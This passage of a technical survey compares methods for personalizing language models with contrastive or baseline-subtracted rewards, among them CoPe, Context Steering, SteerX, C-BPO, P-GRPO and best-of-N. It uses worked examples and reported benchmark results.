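A bigger problem is that a personal model trained only to predict the user's texts learns only what the user tends to write. The formula still produces a number, because any personal model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely its own log-ratio to the baseline model. If both models were perfect, this log-ratio would measure how strongly a text suggests that this user, rather than someone else, wrote it. A text three times as probable under the personal model as under the baseline would triple the odds that the user wrote it.

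The log-ratio is therefore a good guide to preferences only when people want text that resembles their own. That assumption is reasonable for drafting someone's emails, but less so for answering their questions. A person who types short, misspelled questions may still want long answers with correct spelling.

### CoPe

CoPe trains the two models in four steps:

1. Tune a language model on other users' texts for the same task, such as writing headlines. This becomes the generic model.
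2. Tune an adapter on the target user's texts.
3. For each text in the user's history, have the generic model write three alternatives from the same prompt. Keep the one with the lowest implicit reward, which is the least like the user.
4. Train the adapter further with DPO, treating the user's real text as chosen and the alternative as rejected.

Using synthetic alternatives as negative examples avoids the privacy problems that using other people's writing would raise. However, because a language model wrote all the rejected texts and a person wrote all the chosen ones, DPO can lower its loss by learning signs of machine writing, which would be much the same for every user.

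When it writes, CoPe gives each candidate for the next token t a score:

$$s_\alpha(t) = \log p_{\text{user}}(t) - \alpha\log p_{\text{generic}}(t) = (1-\alpha)\log p_{\text{generic}}(t) + \log\frac{p_{\text{user}}(t)}{p_{\text{generic}}(t)}$$

The second form is a population baseline plus a personal deviation, and the contrast weight α controls how much of the baseline to remove. At α = 0, the score is the personal model's log-probability, with the whole baseline included. At α = 1, only the deviation remains, so the top-scoring token may not be the one the user is most likely to write.

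Suppose the personal model gives token A a probability of 0.5, token B 0.3 and token C 0.01, while the generic model gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.0005.

| α | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −1.20 | −4.61 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.64 | −0.97 | −3.85 | A |
| 0.3 | −0.54 | −0.51 | −2.32 | B |
| 1 | −0.18 | 1.10 | 3.00 | C |

The personal model gives A its highest probability, but the generic model gives A an even higher one. B is three times as probable under the personal model as under the generic model, and it scores higher than A once α passes about 0.29. C is 20 times as probable under the personal model and scores higher than B once α passes about 0.64, although the personal model gives it a probability of only 1%. Tiny errors in C's two probabilities could also change their ratio a great deal.

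CoPe guards against such tokens with a plausibility threshold. It considers only tokens whose personal probability is at least τ times that of the most probable token. With τ = 0.1, the value Bu and colleagues use, the cutoff is 0.05. This removes C, so CoPe selects B at α = 1.

Bu and colleagues set α to 0.3 for headlines and paper titles, and to 0.1 for longer texts. At 0.1, the contrast matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. If the generic model gives one token six times the probability of another, the contrast divides the first token's relative score by just 1.2.

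### How much CoPe improves on a personal model

Bu and colleagues tested five tasks: scientific abstracts, product reviews, Reddit posts, news headlines and paper titles. Their main measure was ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that a generated text shares with what the user wrote. CoPe scored on average 10.57% higher than the task-tuned generic model. The gains were 17% on abstracts, 20% on reviews and 12% on posts, but only 3% on headlines and 1% on titles.

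CoPe also beat an ordinary per-user adapter by 5.67% on average. That gain comes from both the extra DPO training and the contrast during writing. On abstracts, the ordinary adapter scored 0.218, DPO training alone raised this to 0.230, and adding the contrast raised it to 0.239. On headlines, the same steps gave 0.181, 0.182 and 0.184.

It's unclear how much of CoPe's gain on longer texts comes from the personal content of the contrast. CoPe used a strong penalty on repeated words for these tasks, and the description of the experiments doesn't make clear whether the other methods did too. A wrong-user control would also help show whether the gain comes from knowledge of the person or from a general improvement in the writing.

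The choice of generic model also mattered. On headlines, CoPe did worst when the denominator came from the original Mistral model, which had no training on the task. The log-ratio then includes everything the personal model has learned about headlines, most of which applies to every headline writer. A generic model trained on other users' headlines cancels more of that shared knowledge.

In one example, a user's headline about a photographer's series ended with "(PHOTOS)". CoPe's headline ended the same way, but the ordinary adapter's didn't. The ending could be the user's habit, but it could equally be the publication's house style, and a match raises the ROUGE-L score in either case.

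The test users for each task were the 100 with the longest histories, which averaged from about 260 entries for Reddit posts to 1,300 for abstracts. So the results don't show that CoPe works with only a few emails from a user. Each user also needs a separately trained adapter.

### One model with and without the user's history

A developer can avoid training an adapter by putting the user's past texts in the prompt. The same language model then plays both parts, as the personal model when it sees the history and as the generic model when it doesn't. He and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as Context Steering. As Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, describe it, Context Steering adds the difference to the model's usual token scores:

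$$\text{score}(t) = \ell(t\mid x,H) + \lambda\big[\ell(t\mid x,H) - \ell(t\mid x,\varnothing)\big]$$

ℓ is the model's score for a token before conversion to a probability, x is the request, H is the history and ∅ is an empty history. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary prompting with the user's texts, and larger values amplify the changes those texts make to the scores.

The formula ranks tokens exactly as CoPe's does with α = λ/(1 + λ) and no plausibility threshold. Dividing every token's score by 1 + λ shows this, since it doesn't change the ranking. A λ of 0.7 therefore corresponds to an α of 0.41. With the probabilities from the earlier example, B would overtake A at λ = 0.40, and C would overtake both at λ = 1.8.

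The difference includes everything the history changes, whether or not it is personal. If the user's past texts are film reviews, they show the model how long a review is and what it usually covers, as anybody's film reviews would. The texts may also share a topic with the request, so amplifying the difference can amplify the topic.

### SteerX and NextQuill

SteerX tries to find the personal parts of a history before amplifying them. It works in three steps:

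1. For each past text, compute every token's log-probability with the user's other texts in the prompt and without them. Keep the tokens whose log-probability rises by at least a threshold, which is 0.7 or 1.0 depending on the task.
2. Have a language model turn the selected tokens into a readable description of the user's style.
3. Use this description, rather than the full history, to compute the difference that λ amplifies. The ordinary part of the score still uses the full history.

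In the experiments, the history consisted of only the two past texts most relevant to the request, so each token was judged against just one other text. A token could pass the test because both texts are about dogs.

SteerX improved only slightly on Context Steering on the main measure, METEOR, which also compares a generated text with the user's real one. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SteerX scored 0.224 and Context Steering 0.217 on reviews, and both scored 0.209 on Reddit posts. With a 14-billion-parameter model, SteerX scored 0.224 and Context Steering 0.218 on reviews, and 0.233 and 0.224 on posts. Zhao and colleagues also report much larger average improvements, but those averages depend heavily on BLEU, another word-overlap measure, which changed by a much larger percentage than the other measures.

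*NextQuill* (Zhao, You and colleagues, 2025) uses the same difference to train a model rather than to guide its writing. It compares the probability of each token in a user's real text with and without the user's history. If the history raises the probability by more than 0.05, the token gets a weight of 0.7 to 0.9 in the training loss, and other tokens get 0.1. A second loss trains the difference between the two sets of predictions to favour the token the user wrote, so the model can't rely only on what it would have written for anyone.

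SteerX and NextQuill can select different tokens because SteerX measures changes in log-probability and NextQuill measures changes in probability. In the earlier example, B rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a change of 0.2 in probability and 1.1 in log-probability, so both methods select it. C rises from 0.0005 to 0.01, a change of about 0.01 in probability but 3.0 in log-probability, so only SteerX selects it. A rare word that the user often uses would show a change like C's, so NextQuill is likely to miss it, but SteerX is more affected by noise in very small probabilities.

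NextQuill trains one model for all users and puts each user's history in the prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.127 ROUGE-L on book reviews, compared with 0.084 for ordinary training on the same kind of prompt. The advantage was smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model (0.246 compared with 0.218). The token weights seem to matter more than the second loss, since on book reviews the weights alone scored 0.112 and the second loss alone scored 0.091.

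SteerX and NextQuill report different results for Context Steering. In SteerX's tests, it usually did better than putting the user's history in the prompt. In NextQuill's tests, it scored lower than the untuned model without personalisation on all four datasets, as measured by ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. On film reviews, it scored 0.015, compared with 0.047 for the untuned model.

A weak language model is a plausible explanation. NextQuill's tests used a 3-billion-parameter model, and a ROUGE-1 of 0.047 suggests that it could barely write a review. In *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, a 14-billion-parameter model with no user data scored 0.228 on reviews from the same Amazon category. Context Steering amplifies the history's effect on the model's output, so it needs a model for which that effect is already sensible.

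### Weighting attributes instead of whole histories

*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference into named attributes such as "concise" or "emotional". To score a response for emotion, it computes the response's log-probability after the instruction "You are an emotional AI assistant" and subtracts the response's log-probability after "You are an AI assistant". Each attribute therefore has its own implicit reward, and adding an attribute requires only another instruction.

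Drift still needs comparisons to determine which attributes a user cares about. For each attribute, it subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and adds up the differences over 50 to 100 comparisons. The user's weights are these totals, scaled so that their squares add up to one. For one PRISM participant who used chatbots for learning languages, the average differences included 1.46 for "concise", −1.19 for "old-fashioned", −1.10 for "exclamatory" and −1.09 for "proverb". If these were the only attributes, the weights would be 0.60, −0.49, −0.45 and −0.45.

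When the system writes, a small model computes how each attribute changes the next token's score, and Drift adds the weighted changes to the main model's scores:

$$\text{score}(t) = \ell_{\text{main}}(t) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i\big[\ell_i(t) - \ell_{\text{base}}(t)\big]$$

Here pᵢ is the user's weight on attribute i, ℓᵢ is the small model's score under that attribute's instruction, and ℓ_base is its score under the plain instruction. Kim and colleagues start with about 40 candidate attributes but, to save computation, write with only the seven that have the largest weights.

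Scaling the weights to length one simplifies the calculation but discards information about uncertainty. A user with one comparison gets as strong a personal adjustment as a user with 100, whereas a penalty on deviation from the baseline would keep the first user close to it. Similar attributes such as "concise" and "brief" would each get a full weight, so the same taste would be counted twice. An attribute that everybody likes gets a high weight for everybody, unless the developer first subtracts the average user's totals.

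With 100 comparisons from each simulated persona, judges preferred Drift's answers to the main model's ordinary answers 61% to 63% of the time. Answers chosen as the best of ten by a small reward model trained on the same comparisons won 52% to 54% of the time. Kim and colleagues found Drift's weights more stable than those from logistic regression. But they fitted the regression to individual responses, labelling each chosen response 1 and each rejected response 0, so the result isn't evidence against Bradley–Terry regression on the difference within each pair.

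Drift needs comparisons, so it doesn't work as it stands for a user who has only texts. The developer could borrow CoPe's synthetic negatives, treating the user's text as chosen and a generic text as rejected, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

### Describing how a user differs from other people

Two methods compare a user's product reviews with other people's reviews of the same product, instead of with a generic model's output. Keeping the product the same removes most differences in topic.

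The method in *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, called difference-aware personalization learning (DPL), makes the comparison in words:

1. Retrieve eight of the user's past reviews that are relevant to the new request.
2. For each one, collect other people's reviews of the same product and convert all the reviews into embeddings, so that similar reviews are close together.
3. Sort the reviews into five clusters. Take the most central review from each of the four clusters that don't contain the user's own.
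4. Have a language model describe how the user's review differs from those four in writing style, emotional tone and content.
5. Summarise the eight descriptions together with the user's own reviews, and put the summary in the prompt.

Clustering covers the main ways people reviewed the product without putting hundreds of reviews into a prompt. The fixed list of dimensions keeps the language model from reporting irrelevant differences.

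Most of the improvement came from using the user's history. On film reviews, METEOR was 0.130 without user data, 0.195 with a summary of the user's history, and 0.199 with DPL, which also compares the user with other users. The corresponding scores were 0.133, 0.196 and 0.204 on music reviews, and 0.151, 0.228 and 0.241 on book reviews. Comparing users added a little in all three categories, but it required several extra calls to a language model.

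*Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* replaces the written descriptions with arithmetic. Its method, difference-aware embedding-based personalization (DEP), takes the embedding of the user's review, e_u, and averages its differences from the embeddings of m other reviews of the same product:

$$e_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(e_u - e_j) = e_u - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_j$$

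This is a deviation from a population baseline because the last term is the average review. If the user's embedding is (3, 1) and two other people's are (1, 1) and (1, 3), their average is (1, 2) and the user's difference from it is (2, −1).

DEP passes both e_u and e_diff through a sparse autoencoder, a network that compresses each list of numbers into a few active features. A second network turns the features into soft prompts, which are vectors that take the place of words in the language model's input. Training changes only these two small networks, not the language model, and adding a new user requires no further training.

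The difference between a user's review and other people's reviews of the same product can reflect an opinion about that product instead of a lasting trait. If everyone else loved a film and the user hated it, the difference is mostly about that film. Comparing several past reviews helps because a habit is more likely than an unusual opinion to recur across products. DEP gives the language model a separate difference for each retrieved review, so the model must identify which parts recur.

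The same paper's tests of DPL also show that the benefit of comparing users depends on the measure. When a 32-billion-parameter model wrote book reviews, DPL scored higher on METEOR than putting past reviews in the prompt (0.300 vs. 0.274), but slightly lower on ROUGE-1 (0.339 vs. 0.340).

### Other people's texts as negative examples

DPL and DEP change the language model's input. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-BPO, which instead uses other people's texts to help train a user's adapter. It treats the user's own texts as thumbs-up examples and other users' texts as thumbs-down examples. DPO couldn't use this data because it needs two responses to the same prompt.

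The reward is again a log-ratio, r = β log(π_user/π_generic), and a threshold δ separates high rewards from low ones. Each text has two possible losses:

$$\ell^{+} = -\log\sigma(r-\delta), \qquad \ell^{-} = -\log\sigma(\delta-r)$$

The loss ℓ⁺ is small when the model classifies a text as the user's, and ℓ⁻ is small when it classifies the text as someone else's. The simplest method minimises the average ℓ⁺ on the user's texts plus the average ℓ⁻ on everyone else's.

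This penalises whatever the user has in common with other people. For example, other people's headlines are short, grammatical and relevant to the article, and the user wants those qualities too. Ma and colleagues tested two existing methods of this kind, KTO and BCO. Both beat an ordinary per-user adapter on ROUGE-L for abstracts, but neither beat it on any of the other four tasks.

C-BPO corrects for the overlap with a technique from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from positive examples and a mixture of unlabelled ones. The correction has four steps:

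1. Treat other people's texts as a mixture. A share α resembles what the user would write, and the remaining 1 − α is genuinely different. This α measures overlap and has nothing to do with CoPe's contrast weight.
2. Let U be the average ℓ⁻ on other people's texts, P the average on the part that resembles the user, and N the average on the part that doesn't. Then U = αP + (1 − α)N.
3. Estimate P from the user's own texts, and solve for the unknown loss: N = (U − αP)/(1 − α).
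4. Minimise the average ℓ⁺ on the user's texts plus this estimate of N, replacing the estimate with zero if it is negative:

$$L = L^{+} + \frac{\max\{0,\; U - \alpha P\}}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose α = 0.4, U = 1.0 and P = 1.6. The texts that resemble the user account for 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 of the average loss of 1.0. The different texts account for the remaining 0.36, and dividing that by their share of 0.6 gives N = 0.6.

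The fourth step matters because the adapter can memorise the user's texts. P could then rise to 3.0 while U stays at 1.0, and the estimate would be (1.0 − 1.2)/0.6 = −0.33. Without the limit at zero, training could keep lowering the loss by raising P.

### What the correction changes

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the correction would not change how the reward ranks texts. The uncorrected method would learn the logarithm of how much more common a text is in the user's writing than in everyone else's. The corrected method would make the same comparison, but only against the part of everyone else's writing that is unlike the user's. Because everyone else's writing is a fixed mixture of writing like the user's and writing unlike it, a text that scores higher than another under one method also does so under the other.

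The overlap does change the strength of the preferences, however. With α = 0.4 again, a text three times as common in the user's writing as in the genuinely different part of the baseline scores log 3 = 1.10 with the correction but only 0.51 without it. A text one third as common scores −1.10 with the correction and −0.79 without it. The overlap therefore weakens rewards for the user's distinctive traits more than it weakens penalties for other people's.

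This matters when the adapter generates text, because its probabilities combine the reward with the generic model's probabilities. If the reward is weak, the adapter may produce the same text as the generic model.

To estimate α, Ma and colleagues train a classifier on text embeddings to tell the user's texts from other people's. They divide its average prediction on other people's texts by its average prediction on the user's held-out texts. If the averages are 0.2 and 0.8, α is 0.25. But a classifier can also separate people by topic. If one user reviews cameras and everyone else reviews films, α will be low even if they all write in the same way.

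Real data don't strictly satisfy the mixture assumption either, since other people's texts are not partly the user's. Ma and colleagues argue that these texts instead share features with the user's, such as knowledge of the task and common stylistic habits. This makes α more a tuning parameter with a sensible interpretation than a quantity with a true value.

A more direct test of the correction used a group of similar users. After training with BCO, the adapter gave their texts much lower probabilities than before, even though the target user wrote similarly. C-BPO reduced this unwanted drop. In another test, C-BPO gained most when the other users were very different from the target user, and it needed a larger α when they were similar.

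| ROUGE-L | Task-tuned model | Per-user adapter | BCO | CoPe | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.231 | 0.239 | 0.269 |
| Product reviews | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.132 | 0.146 | 0.154 |
| Reddit posts | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| Headlines | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.198 |
| Paper titles | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.443 | 0.461 | 0.481 |

C-BPO beat CoPe on four of the five tasks, and by an average of 5.7% across all five. The scores for CoPe and the two simpler baselines are identical to those Bu and colleagues published, so Ma and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. Differences in settings could therefore account for some of the gap. Ma and colleagues did run BCO themselves, so that comparison is better evidence that the correction helps.

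C-BPO needs other people's raw writing each time it trains a new user's adapter, so it can't be used where privacy rules keep each person's data on their own device. Extra negative examples can also worsen results. When Ma and colleagues used less than half of a user's history, including 1.5 texts from other people for every text from the user worked less well than including equal numbers.

### An empty profile or another user

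*Training-Free VLM Personalization via Calibrated Residual Decoding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares two baselines in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The model computes the log-probability of each possible answer with the user's profile (s⁺), with another user's profile (s⁻), and with no profile (s⁰).

The contrast is worth trying because profiles often have too little effect. On two kinds of question where the profile matters, the model got 24% wrong with the user's profile in the prompt. In 84% of those errors, it gave the same answer as without the profile.

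Yu and colleagues tested adding each of two contrasts to the user's score, one with an empty profile (s⁺ − s⁰) and one with another user (s⁺ − s⁻). Across five models and three benchmarks, the contrast with another user was more accurate in 12 of 15 cases. On average, it beat ordinary prompting by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the contrast with an empty profile.

Most of that advantage comes from recognising things in photographs. On one benchmark, where the profile is a reference picture and the other "user" is a different subject of the same type, contrasting with another user scored 5.8 points higher on average. For example, a picture of another dog helps show which details identify the dog in the profile. On the benchmark with written profiles, the contrast scored only 0.5 points higher.

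Even that small lead doesn't show that real people make better baselines, because many of the "another user" profiles weren't real. Yu and colleagues reversed the user's stated preferences where possible and used other users' profiles only when it wasn't. Suppose the user's profile raises an answer's score by d above the empty-profile score s⁰, and the reversed profile lowers it by d. Then s⁺ − s⁻ = 2d, while s⁺ − s⁰ = d. Doubling the weight on the empty-profile contrast would have the same effect as using the reversed profile, so a fair comparison would tune that weight separately for each baseline.

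Using another real person's profile as the baseline, instead of an empty one, removes the effect that any profile has on the score. Suppose any profile raises an answer's score by 1.0, perhaps because it prompts the model to talk about personal tastes. This user's tastes add another 0.5, and the other user's subtract 0.3. Subtracting the score with an empty profile gives 1.5, of which 1.0 has nothing to do with this user. Subtracting the score with the other user's profile gives 0.8, which excludes the shared effect but includes 0.3 from the other user's tastes.

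The full method uses both contrasts and reduces their influence when they don't clearly favour one answer:

$$S(y) = s^{+}(y) + \gamma\, C(y), \qquad C(y) = 1.25\,\big(s^{+}(y)-s^{-}(y)\big) + 1.25\,\big(s^{+}(y)-s^{0}(y)\big)$$

To find γ, Yu and colleagues divide each C(y) by 1.25 and convert the results to probabilities. γ is 1 if all the probability falls on one answer and 0 if it is spread evenly. With two possible answers, a gap of 2.5 in C gives γ = 0.47, so the method applies about half of the adjustment. A gap of 0.25 gives γ = 0.01, so the method applies almost none of it.

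This caution helps most when the profile is irrelevant. On a general test of image understanding, the model scored 84.8% with no profile. With an irrelevant profile, accuracy fell to 75.2% at full-strength contrast and to 81.6% with γ. The remaining 3.2-point loss suggests that a concentrated contrast isn't always relevant, because γ measures whether the profiles point towards a particular answer, and an irrelevant profile can do that by accident.

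With written histories, a developer could reduce the effect of any one person's peculiarities by averaging the scores from several real users who have done the same task. In the example with the shared effect of 1.0, the contrast would approach 0.5, the part that belongs to this user, as the others' tastes averaged out. DEP already averages embeddings this way. Averaging token scores would take an extra pass through the language model for each person, so a small, varied group like DPL's four representative reviewers would be a practical start.

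## Using a personal score to choose or train responses

A developer can use a personal reward in three ways. Best-of-N scores several finished responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reward-guided decoding adds the reward to the language model's token scores during generation. Policy training changes the language model, or a small adapter added to it, so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

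Best-of-N needs no further training, but the language model has to write N responses for every one the user sees. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) measured about 1.5 seconds to write a news headline with a four-billion-parameter model and 2.3 milliseconds to score it with a smaller reward model. At those speeds, writing 30 headlines one after another would take 45 seconds, and scoring them would add 0.07 seconds. Writing them in parallel shortens the wait but still takes far more computation than writing one.

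Guided decoding writes a single response but scores several possible next tokens at every step. With ten candidates per step, a 200-token answer requires 2,000 reward calculations. Policy training does the extra computation in advance, and the finished model writes each answer in one pass. If each user has a separate adapter, each adapter needs its own training run, so the computation grows with the number of users. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, consider reinforcement learning for each user infeasible at scale. Training one policy for everybody and describing the user in its prompt takes less computation.

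### Why the deviation alone is a poor target

All three uses require a decision about how much weight to give the personal part of the reward. If β is that weight, the score is

$$s_\beta(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + \beta\,\delta_u(x,y)$$

Suppose there are three candidate answers. A has a population baseline of 2.0 and a deviation of −0.5 for this user, B has 1.5 and +0.6, and C has −3.0 and +2.0.

| β | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Highest score |
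|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −3.0 | A |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | −1.0 | B |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 | B |
| 4 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 | C |

A wins until β reaches about 0.45, B wins from there to about 3.2, and C wins beyond that. C might be a one-line reply that gets the facts wrong. A user who loves brevity minds it less than most people do, which gives it a large positive deviation. But the user's actual reward is the score at β = 1, where B leads C by 3.1, so this user would choose B over C about 96% of the time. Ranking by the deviation alone is equivalent to making β infinite, and it picks the answer that the user likes least. (CoPe's contrast weight α has the same effect, with β = 1/(1 − α).)

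If both terms were exact, β = 1 would always be right. A developer might raise β to offset the shrinkage caused by a penalty on deviations, or lower it because a deviation fitted to a few comparisons is noisy. Held-out comparisons can help with this choice only if they include some bad answers. If every pair resembles A and B, any β above 0.45 orders the pairs correctly, and the comparisons can't show whether that β would wrongly favor C.

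### When removing the baseline helps

In one study of product recommendation, the baseline itself did damage. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that recommends products by writing their identifiers. They trained it on the histories of Amazon users, then with reinforcement learning. The reward came from a collaborative-filtering model, which predicts a user's next choice from patterns in many people's histories.

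The language model was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model wrote 16 recommendations for each user, and GRPO reinforced those whose reward was above the average of the 16 and discouraged the rest.

Training on the full score made the recommendations less varied. Before it, the model ranked 1,317 different beauty products first for at least one of 15,750 test users. Afterwards it ranked only 837 first. To find out why, Li and colleagues split the score for user u and product i into two parts:

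$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i)$$

The item mean m(i), a product's average score over 4,000 sampled histories, is a population baseline. The residual ε(u,i) is the deviation of the user's score from that mean. Separate models were trained on each part, and two controls used other rewards. The hit rate in the table is the share of users whose real next product was among the model's top ten.

| Reward during training | Distinct top products | Hit rate |
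|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1,317 | 8.51% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% |
| Rule based on the user's real next product | 1,659 | 8.76% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.43% |
| Item mean only | 32 | 3.18% |
| Full score minus item mean | 1,830 | 8.13% |

Training with the random reward changed almost nothing, so reinforcement learning doesn't narrow recommendations by itself. The rule-based control is harder to interpret because it used a higher learning rate. The full score was personal, since the collaborative-filtering model put 3,407 different products first when it ranked them directly, without a language model.

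A plausible explanation is that the item mean is easier to learn than the residual. The mean is the same for every user, so the language model can raise its reward by making a few products more likely for everyone. To raise the residual, it has to match products to particular users' histories. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, but this doesn't solve the problem because it subtracts the same amount from all 16 recommendations.

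On the beauty data, removing the mean lowered the hit rate from 8.43% to 8.13%, a statistically significant loss. However, the hit rate rose from 3.15% to 3.92% among users whose next product was moderately popular. In three other set-ups, which used sports products or a different kind of identifier, removing the mean raised the overall hit rate by 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points compared with the full score. It also widened the range of recommendations in all three, but not back to the starting model's level.

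Removing only part of the item mean worked better on the beauty data. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so only the ratio between the item mean and the personal part matters. Keeping a share w of the item mean is therefore the same as setting β to 1/w.

| Share of item mean kept | Equivalent β | Distinct top products | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200% | 0.5 | 358 | 7.37% |
| 100% | 1 | 837 | 8.43% |
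| 50% | 2 | 1,349 | 8.50% |
| 25% | 4 | 1,624 | 8.41% |
| 0% | infinite | 1,830 | 8.13% |

Keeping half of the mean brought back the starting model's variety with practically no loss of accuracy.

An infinite β did only mild harm here because the candidates included nothing like C. The system could write only identifiers of real products, the starting model already made sensible suggestions, and training was short and included a penalty for drifting. Free-form text has no catalogue of acceptable answers, and the population baseline may be the only term that penalizes a false or incoherent answer. Removing the baseline can therefore help when every candidate is acceptable and the shared part of the reward outweighs the personal part, but it does harm when the candidates differ in quality and nothing else checks for that. Variety is also less useful in a chatbot than in a shop, since a factual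 question can have one right answer for everybody.

For text, a developer could combine the two approaches by first discarding every candidate whose baseline is more than a set amount, such as 1.0, below the highest baseline, then using a high β on the rest. In the three-answer example, this removes C, and B wins however large β becomes. Neither the recommender study nor the studies of personal rewards for text below tested this rule, so it would need its own trial.

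### Normalising rewards within a cluster of users

Personalized GRPO (P-GRPO) also changes what GRPO subtracts, but leaves the population baseline in the reward. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sort users into clusters with similar preferences. For each cluster c, they track the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of all its rewards so far.

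These determine the advantage, which is the number that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages a response. For a response with reward R, in a group with mean μ_G and standard deviation σ_G, the two versions are

$$A_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R-\mu_G}{\sigma_G}, \qquad A_{\text{P-GRPO}} = \frac{R-\mu_c}{\sigma_c} = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_c}\,A_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\mu_G-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

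Suppose a group has two responses with rewards of 0.5 and 0.7, and the cluster's mean reward is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −1 and +1, so it discourages the first. P-GRPO gives them +1 and +2, reinforcing both, because both rewards are above the cluster's mean.

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO favours the majority because it treats rewards from different kinds of user as interchangeable. That is hard to reconcile with their algorithm, in which every group contains responses to one prompt for one type of user, so the group mean is already specific to that type. The last term in the formula is the same for every response in a group, so it leaves the average direction of a basic policy-gradient update unchanged, although it can make individual updates noisier. The factor σ_G/σ_c probably matters more, because GRPO scales every group's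 rewards to the same spread, while P-GRPO gives more influence to prompts whose responses differ more in reward.

P-GRPO gave slightly better results than GRPO. On one task, picking a user's next film from four options given the user's profile and history, an eight-billion-parameter model got 65.8% right when trained with P-GRPO and 63.8% with GRPO. The clusters contributed to this, since ten clusters gave higher training rewards than one, and assigning users to the ten clusters at random removed the gain.

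The evidence on writing is weaker. On book reviews, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.608 to 0.614 and ROUGE-L fell from 0.360 to 0.359. That dataset had no user profiles, so the team used each review's star rating as its cluster. The test therefore measures whether the model can write a favourable or unfavourable review, not whether it can match a particular person's style.

### Sparse reward experts

P-GRPO takes the reward as given. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, make the reward itself easier to adapt, using a mixture of experts. Each expert is a small reward head on a frozen network. A router reads the prompt and gives the experts weights π_k(x) that add up to one:

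$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

The experts form a shared basis, and a router sets their weights for each prompt. Ordinary training leaves the weights almost even and the experts nearly alike, so reweighting them changes little. The team added three penalties to prevent this. The first pushes the router to use few experts for any one prompt, the second pushes it to use all of them across a batch, and the third reduces the correlation between different experts' reward gaps.

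They trained 20 experts on general preference data and froze them. To adapt to a new preference, they updated only the router, using 50 examples. The test data, Reasonable Preference Reversal, contains pairs of answers whose ranking depends on which quality someone wants, such as humour or scientific rigour. Across seven such qualities, accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%. The same architecture without the penalties gained 9.6 points and reached 53.5%. With the penalties, just five examples raised accuracy by 14 points.

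Wanting more humour is a much simpler preference than a person's whole taste, and the starting accuracy of 46% left a lot of room for improvement. On PersonalLLM's simulated users, the sparse experts gained only 2.5 points, but the ordinary experts lost 0.7 points, so the penalties helped there too.

Wang and colleagues also used GRPO to train language models on the adapted reward, for creativity and for scientific rigour. These models beat those trained on the unadapted reward 53.0% to 45.5% on creativity and 52.0% to 44.5% on scientific rigour. The margin was 7.5 points for both qualities, even though adaptation had raised reward accuracy much more for creativity (by 31 and 43 points on the test's two kinds) than for scientific rigour (by 7.5 points).

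### How much best-of-N can gain

Best-of-N works only if the candidates vary and the reward can tell which are better. Zhang and He approximate the expected quality of the selected response as

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\,\sqrt{\ln N}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, ρ is the correlation between the reward and true quality, and c is a constant of at most √2. The gain grows slowly with the number of candidates, so doubling the gain from four candidates takes 256. If ρ is zero, extra candidates don't improve the selected response, and if ρ is negative, they make it worse.

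The tests covered headlines, paper titles, abstracts, product reviews and posts, and measured quality by ROUGE overlap with what the user wrote. On headlines, a reward model trained on everyone's data had an effective ρ of 0.02. For a third of users, its scores were nearly unrelated to quality. Among the others, it ranked candidates in roughly the wrong order on 45% of requests. Separate reward models for each user did slightly better, with an effective ρ of 0.09, but some of them gave almost the same score to every candidate.

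Zhang and He's remedy is a per-user model that predicts both a score m and a variance s² for each candidate. If y is the candidate's real ROUGE score, the main part of the loss is

$$\tfrac12\log s^2 + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}$$

The model can raise the variance s² on examples it can't predict. Quadrupling s² cuts an example's influence on m to a quarter, so unpredictable examples distort the rest of the model less. The first term of the loss stops the model from raising s² everywhere. A second loss sharpens the ranking among good candidates. After training, the system selects by m alone, because also using s² didn't help.

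This raised the effective ρ on headlines to 0.47. With 30 candidates, ROUGE rose from 0.129 to 0.179, about halfway to the 0.230 that perfect selection would have achieved. But the test users were the 30 with the longest histories. With half of each user's training data, ROUGE was 0.141, and with a tenth it was 0.130, barely above random selection, so the method isn't suited to new users. The jump from 0.141 to 0.179 is strangely large, given that the model's overall correlation with ROUGE rose only from 0.89 to 0.92.

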